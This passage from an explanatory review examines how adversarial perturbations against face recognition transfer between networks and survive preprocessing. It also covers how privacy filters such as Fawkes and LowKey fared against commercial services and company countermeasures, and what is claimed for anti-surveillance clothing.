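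These results show that a perturbation can affect two networks trained for different tasks. They are not evidence that inherited weights are responsible, since the shared design, the shared subject matter or a general sensitivity to noise could each explain them. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' attacks on a public model's labels almost never fooled the new systems, despite the shared layers. The difference may be that the one-step attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed instead of looking for the smallest change that works.

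### Starting from a more robust backbone

If fine-tuned models inherit fragile patterns, a backbone with fewer of them should be a safer starting point. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the ImageNet model on perturbed images before fine-tuning it as usual. The table gives accuracy before and after their attack, which again had full access to the model.

| Images | Ordinary pretraining | Adversarial pretraining |
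|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 89.8% → 15.7% | 86.0% → 75.4% |
| Cars | 81.3% → 18.6% | 61.9% → 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% → 1.3% | 95.8% → 66.1% |
| Printed letters | 99.9% → 2.9% | 99.9% → 99.3% |

Much of the robustness survived ordinary fine-tuning, although accuracy on unaltered pictures of cars fell by about 19 points. Zhang and colleagues improved the results further by penalising steep features during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 66.1% to 88.6% and barely reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

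A larger backbone also helped, though much less. On average across the seven collections, the attack removed 81% of a fine-tuned ResNet-18's accuracy and 69% of that of a WideResNet-101-2, which takes up more than ten times as much storage.

These tests measure resistance to white-box attacks with a very small budget, not to transferred attacks. The difference matters because, as Awad and colleagues found on ImageNet, adversarially trained targets can be very vulnerable to perturbations from adversarially trained sources. If a developer builds a face recogniser on a public robust backbone, an attacker can download that backbone and use it as the source. Mamede and colleagues leave the effect of robust pretraining on transfer to future work. A useful test of that effect would have to include an attacker who uses the same backbone.

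## Tests on complete recognition systems

In most of the experiments so far, the altered picture reached the target network almost exactly as the attacker had made it. A complete recognition system first finds the face, then crops, aligns and resizes it, and the website that hosted the picture may already have compressed the file. These steps change the pixels, so a perturbation can fail even if the attacker has an exact copy of the network.

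### What happens before the network

Suppose the attacker's face detector draws a box 500 pixels wide around Anna's face, and the software shrinks it to the 112 pixels that the network needs. Each pixel of the crop then spans about 4.5 pixels of the photograph's width. If the detector at the door draws a box 600 pixels wide, each pixel spans about 5.4. The noise is still on the same parts of Anna's face, but her face is smaller and in a different place in the crop. The noise therefore falls on different points of the network's sampling grid than it did in the first crop, which the attacker used to compute the gradient.

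Alignment should remove much of this difference, though detectors can still disagree slightly about where the facial landmarks are.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns. It stores the fine patterns less precisely and drops many of them. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next can vanish, while a change spread over a wider patch of skin mostly survives.

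### One network, seven face detectors

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (October 2025), Croft, Du and colleagues measured how much of an attack's effect is lost in preprocessing, before the photograph reaches the network. They used the same ArcFace model to compute the perturbations and to recognise the altered photographs, so the loss could not come from differences between networks. They changed only the face detector or the resizing method.

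They took 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 people and altered each one with three dodging attacks. The first was the repeated sign method with momentum. The second, TIP-IM, also rotates and shifts the picture at random and steers it towards other people's faces. The third was a version of LowKey that used only the one ArcFace model. With seven detectors and four resizing methods, this produced 33 sets of altered photographs.

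The table shows results for the LowKey photographs computed with a detector called MTCNN. The similarity is between each altered photograph and its original, so it would be 1 without an attack. The success rates use thresholds set for a false acceptance rate of 5%. The last two columns are for a modified attack, explained below.

| Detector in the recognition system | Similarity | Success rate | Similarity, modified attack | Success rate, modified attack |
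|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN (same as the attacker's) | −0.58 | 100% | −0.17 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | −0.01 | 99% | −0.07 | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.04 | 98% | −0.06 | 100% |
| OpenCV | 0.39 | 66% | 0.16 | 90% |
| CenterFace | 0.46 | 94% | 0.20 | 100% |
| Dlib | 0.56 | 96% | 0.27 | 100% |
| MediaPipe | 0.57 | 95% | 0.29 | 100% |

Changing only the detector raised the similarity between the altered photographs and their originals from −0.58 to as much as 0.57. The attack's success rate fell much less, and higher similarity didn't always mean a lower success rate. The rate was lowest with OpenCV, although three other detectors left the photographs more similar to their originals. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, and the thresholds for those three were probably higher. Their success rate also counts every altered photograph that failed to match, including any that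 would have failed without the attack.

Comparing attacks on the same system avoids the problem of different thresholds. Against the system with OpenCV's detector, LowKey succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker used that detector too, 66% with MTCNN and 22% with CenterFace or MediaPipe. The drop from 100% to 22% was the largest in the study.

The face detectors MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLOv8 produce similar bounding boxes, and LowKey's perturbations lost little of their success when moved from one of these detectors to another. But the overlap between boxes is a poor predictor of how much success an attack loses. For attacks computed with CenterFace, overlap accounted for only about 15% of the variation in that loss.

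The resizing method hardly mattered in most cases. LowKey kept the similarity between −0.45 and −0.59 in all 16 combinations of the attacker's and the system's resizing methods. These attacks computed their gradients through the resizing step, so the noise already had to survive being shrunk. The exception was the momentum attack with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps single pixels instead of averaging them. It left the similarity at 0.87 or more. The attack was almost as weak when the system also used nearest-neighbour resizing, so a mismatch between the two methods can't be the cause.

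A perturbation can also change how the face is cropped. For the main tests, Croft and colleagues located each face in the original photograph and used the same box for the altered one, whereas a real system would have to find the face in the altered photograph. When they ran MTCNN on both photographs, the noise moved the box slightly, and LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

The modified attack averages the gradient over crops from several detectors and over several resizing methods, much as other attacks average over random shifts. It was somewhat less effective with MTCNN but more effective with the other detectors. However, its crops came from the same software library as the tests, so the gain may be smaller for a detector the attacker has never used.

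The study has two weaknesses. It used photographs that were already aligned and did not test alignment separately, so it may overstate the loss in systems that align faces by their landmarks. The size of the perturbations is also unclear. Croft and colleagues give limits of 8 or 12 steps out of 255, but they report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, which would normally mean a typical change of about 60 steps. They also expect that success rates would fall much further if the attacks had a noise budget, so the software may not have enforced the stated limits.

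Experiments such as the LowKey matrix change the network but prepare the photograph the same way each time. Croft and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and varied the preparation. An attacker facing an unknown system has to deal with differences in both at once, and Croft and colleagues leave that combination to later work.

### What Fawkes and LowKey try to do

Filters that protect photographs from face recognition have to work in this situation. For example, Anna might run her pictures through a filter and post them online, where a company may collect them under her name. Later, the company tries to identify her in a new picture, perhaps from a security camera. She has no control over that picture, so any protection has to come from the filter's changes to the ones she posted.

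Fawkes, a photo filter released in July 2020, is meant to spoil the data that a company uses to train a face recognition model. If the company trains the model on a user's altered pictures, the model should learn to associate the user with features that the filter added. The user's real face lacks those features, so the model should fail to recognise it in an unaltered photograph. Researchers call this data poisoning.

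LowKey, which Cherepanova and colleagues released in January 2021, is designed for cases where a company uses an already trained model and doesn't train on the user's photographs. The company computes embeddings with that model, stores them in a gallery and searches for the closest match. The filter therefore moves the embedding of each posted photograph away from that of the original, with a penalty for visible changes.

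Both filters compute their changes on known face models and rely on those changes transferring to the unknown one. They can also work in situations they weren't designed for. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested LowKey and an updated Fawkes on systems trained in different ways. Systems that froze a face model and trained only a new final layer on the altered pictures misidentified the protected person at least 93% of the time. The rate was 73% to 77% for systems that retrained the whole model or searched for the closest embedding.

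### The 2021 test on Amazon and Microsoft

Cherepanova and colleagues compared the two filters on Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Face, commercial services whose models are secret. They altered the gallery photographs of 100 people from FaceScrub and searched with unaltered ones. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person. The 2021 results don't describe the services as they are now.

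| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery with Fawkes | Gallery with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, rank-1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, rank-50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, rank-1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Several design differences could explain the gap. The original Fawkes computed its changes on a single face model, while LowKey used four with different backbones and heads. LowKey also includes detection, alignment and resizing in its calculation, and it requires the change to work on a blurred copy. It has no fixed perturbation budget, so it may alter the pictures more. Cherepanova and colleagues describe the effects of both filters as noticeable. Fawkes adds marks that can look like a moustache or lines on the nose.

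The test on the two services can't separate these causes, but experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point to the choice of source model. The original version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the model used to compute its perturbations. An April 2021 update used a newer source model, and its perturbations transferred to three other well-known face models. All the photographs were already cropped and aligned, so a different detector can't explain why the original version's perturbations failed to transfer.

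LowKey's developers ran the comparison, so its results call for caution. They used Fawkes's published code at its strongest setting, but they chose the photographs and the measures. A search of stored embeddings suits LowKey's design better than Fawkes's. The Microsoft service should have been more favourable to Fawkes because it updated its model on the uploaded gallery, yet it still recognised 74.2% of the probes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who worked on neither filter, also found LowKey effective against conventional face models, but they did not repeat the test on commercial services.

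Compression made little difference. When Cherepanova and colleagues saved the LowKey pictures as JPEG files, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy rose from 2.4% to 3.8% and Microsoft's rank-1 accuracy from 0.1% to 0.2%. One would expect such a small effect from a filter that favours smooth changes. The researchers don't say how strongly they compressed the files, and a social media site may compress more heavily or also shrink the picture.

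Protection was much weaker on full-size photographs. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon's service had a rank-1 accuracy of 11.0% and a rank-50 accuracy of 32.5% against the strongest version of LowKey, compared with a rank-50 accuracy of 98.5% on unaltered pictures. Microsoft's service recognised nobody at that strength, but it recognised 75.5% of probes with the weakest version, compared with 86.0% with no filter. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to the unknown detection, alignment and resizing steps, which affect large pictures more. Later results from Croft and colleagues make this explanation more plausible.

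The number of gallery photographs per person also mattered. These ten people had an average of 17 each. With only five each, Amazon's rank-50 accuracy fell from 32.5% to 11%. A search succeeds if any one of a person's photographs is close enough to the probe, so each additional photograph adds another chance of a match despite the filter.

### Published photographs cannot be changed

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues object to the whole approach because a company that has collected Anna's altered photograph can replace or retrain its recogniser whenever it likes, while she can't change the collected copy. Her perturbation has to fool every model the company will use for as long as her face stays recognisable, which may be decades.

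Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways for a company to exploit this advantage. In the first, the company knows about the filters, which anyone can use. It can run them on a public collection of faces and train its model to give the altered and unaltered pictures of a person similar embeddings. The researchers did this with photographs of 265 people. Before the extra training, the model misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time and unprotected people 8% of the time. Afterwards, it recognised people who had used Fawkes or LowKey as accurately as it recognised everyone else.

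This is easier than ordinary adversarial training, where the attacker can compute a new perturbation against the improved model, because here the perturbations are already fixed. A company could also train a network to detect altered pictures and discard them. The researchers' detector was right 99.8% of the time on people it had not seen in training, both for LowKey and for the strongest setting of Fawkes.

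In the second approach, the company knows nothing about the filters and waits for a better model. The updated Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the model used to compute its perturbations, but it failed on MagFace, which had appeared a month before the update. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. That model misidentified protected people only 16% of the time, compared with about 8% for unprotected people.

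The result with CLIP is weaker support for waiting than it first appears. Fine-tuning CLIP in the usual way made it more accurate on faces but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. Mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restored the resistance, but the paper describes the chosen proportion by its results on both accuracy and LowKey. A company unaware of LowKey would not have had the LowKey result to guide it. MagFace was newer than LowKey and remained vulnerable, so a newer model doesn't automatically resist an older filter, though the company can keep trying newer ones.

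An experiment on everyday photographs gives broader evidence that perturbations lose their effect over time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations on four ImageNet networks from 2015 or earlier, with a budget of 16 out of 255. A ResNet-101 from the end of 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, and a vision transformer from 2020 classified 57% correctly. On unaltered pictures, their accuracy was 76% and 83%. The later networks also differed more in design from the four source networks, so the decline may reflect growing dissimilarity as much as general progress.

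Users also could not restore their protection by switching to an updated filter. The model targeted by the Fawkes update misidentified a person 100% of the time when all of that person's photographs carried the updated perturbation, but only 6% of the time when half carried the original one instead. Even one unaltered photograph could greatly reduce the protection, and most people already have some online.

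### Possible replies

In *FoggySight* (2020), Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno propose that people post decoy photographs to protect one another, which could help someone whose unaltered pictures are already public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues respond that a company can ignore everything posted after the first filters appeared and match new photographs against the older ones. This objection is strong for adults with a long history online, but weaker for people who were children in 2020 or had posted nothing by then.

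A filter could also use secret randomness for each user, so that a model trained to resist one person's perturbations would not resist another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this possibility but call the design of such a filter an open problem, and they add that a company could still wait for a better model.

The filters could still be useful even if they don't work forever or against everyone. A company that uses an off-the-shelf model and never checks for altered pictures may fail to recognise some people for years. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that LowKey doesn't always protect its users and that specially built systems may get around it, so they advise people to remain cautious about what they post. People who rely on a filter may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

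Recent evidence doesn't settle how well the filters work now. Croft and colleagues retested LowKey in 2025, but with one source model and the same ArcFace model as the target, so their study doesn't measure transfer to newer networks. Parlayıcı and colleagues' 2026 tests of two makeup-based methods found that impersonation usually failed once the thresholds were set properly. No retest of Fawkes or LowKey on commercial services appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

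### Clothing that targets detectors

The order of moves is different when someone changes their appearance in front of a camera, because the system's owner has to choose a model first and the person on camera can then adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this favours the person on camera, at least if that person can find out what works.

Most of the patterned clothing sold to confuse computer vision systems does not target face recognition networks, although news coverage in the summer of 2026 often presented it as a way to defeat facial recognition. A person detector looks for human figures in a scene, a face detector looks for faces, and a recognition network computes an embedding from a cropped face. A shirt lies outside that crop, so it can affect recognition only by making the face detector miss the face or draw the box in the wrong place. The printed eyeglass frames,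 face masks and forehead patches in earlier experiments were inside the crop, so they could affect the embedding directly.

*Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (List, 2026) describes a brightly coloured fabric by the German designer Simon Weckert that aims to stop software from recognising the wearer as a person. This is an attack on detection, so recognition can go ahead as usual if a separate face detector still finds the wearer's face. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* also covers infrared-reflective gear that hides the face behind glare. The glare keeps the camera from getting a usable picture and does not exploit a network's gradients.

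noRecognition, a project by the security researcher Bill Swearingen, has broader aims. In an interview from June 2026, Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, reports that Swearingen was developing patterns against person detection, face detection and face recognition. His software takes pictures of people in plain clothes, replaces the clothing with a generated pattern and records how ten surveillance models respond. Sometimes a model still finds the person but loses the face, and sometimes it misses the person altogether. Much of this work was still in simulation, and Swearingen hoped to test printed fabric in front of real cameras by August.

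Fast Company Middle East (2026) described a crowdfunded clothing line promoted as able to scramble 11 computer vision models. The August demonstration covered by TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) used a car in front of a Flock surveillance camera, so it did not test face recognition. The evidence that it worked is Swearingen's own account. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) notes that the project's published material explains little about how the patterns work.

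The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. Experts in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) similarly caution that the effect depends on the system and the conditions.

One reporter's test shows how much the result depends on the system. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, the reporter walked in front of a consumer security camera that sends a phone alert when it detects a human. All the garments from one maker and all four products from another prevented the alert, but the same garments failed against a program that estimates the positions of people's limbs. Glasses designed to block or reflect infrared light didn't prevent the camera's alert, but they stopped the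 reporter's iPhone and a colleague's Windows computer from recognising their owners.

The review does not give the number of trials and includes no test of whether the garments affect face recognition. The failed logins are also limited evidence about surveillance, because face login on these devices uses infrared light, which the glasses are made to disrupt, while many surveillance systems use ordinary colour photographs.
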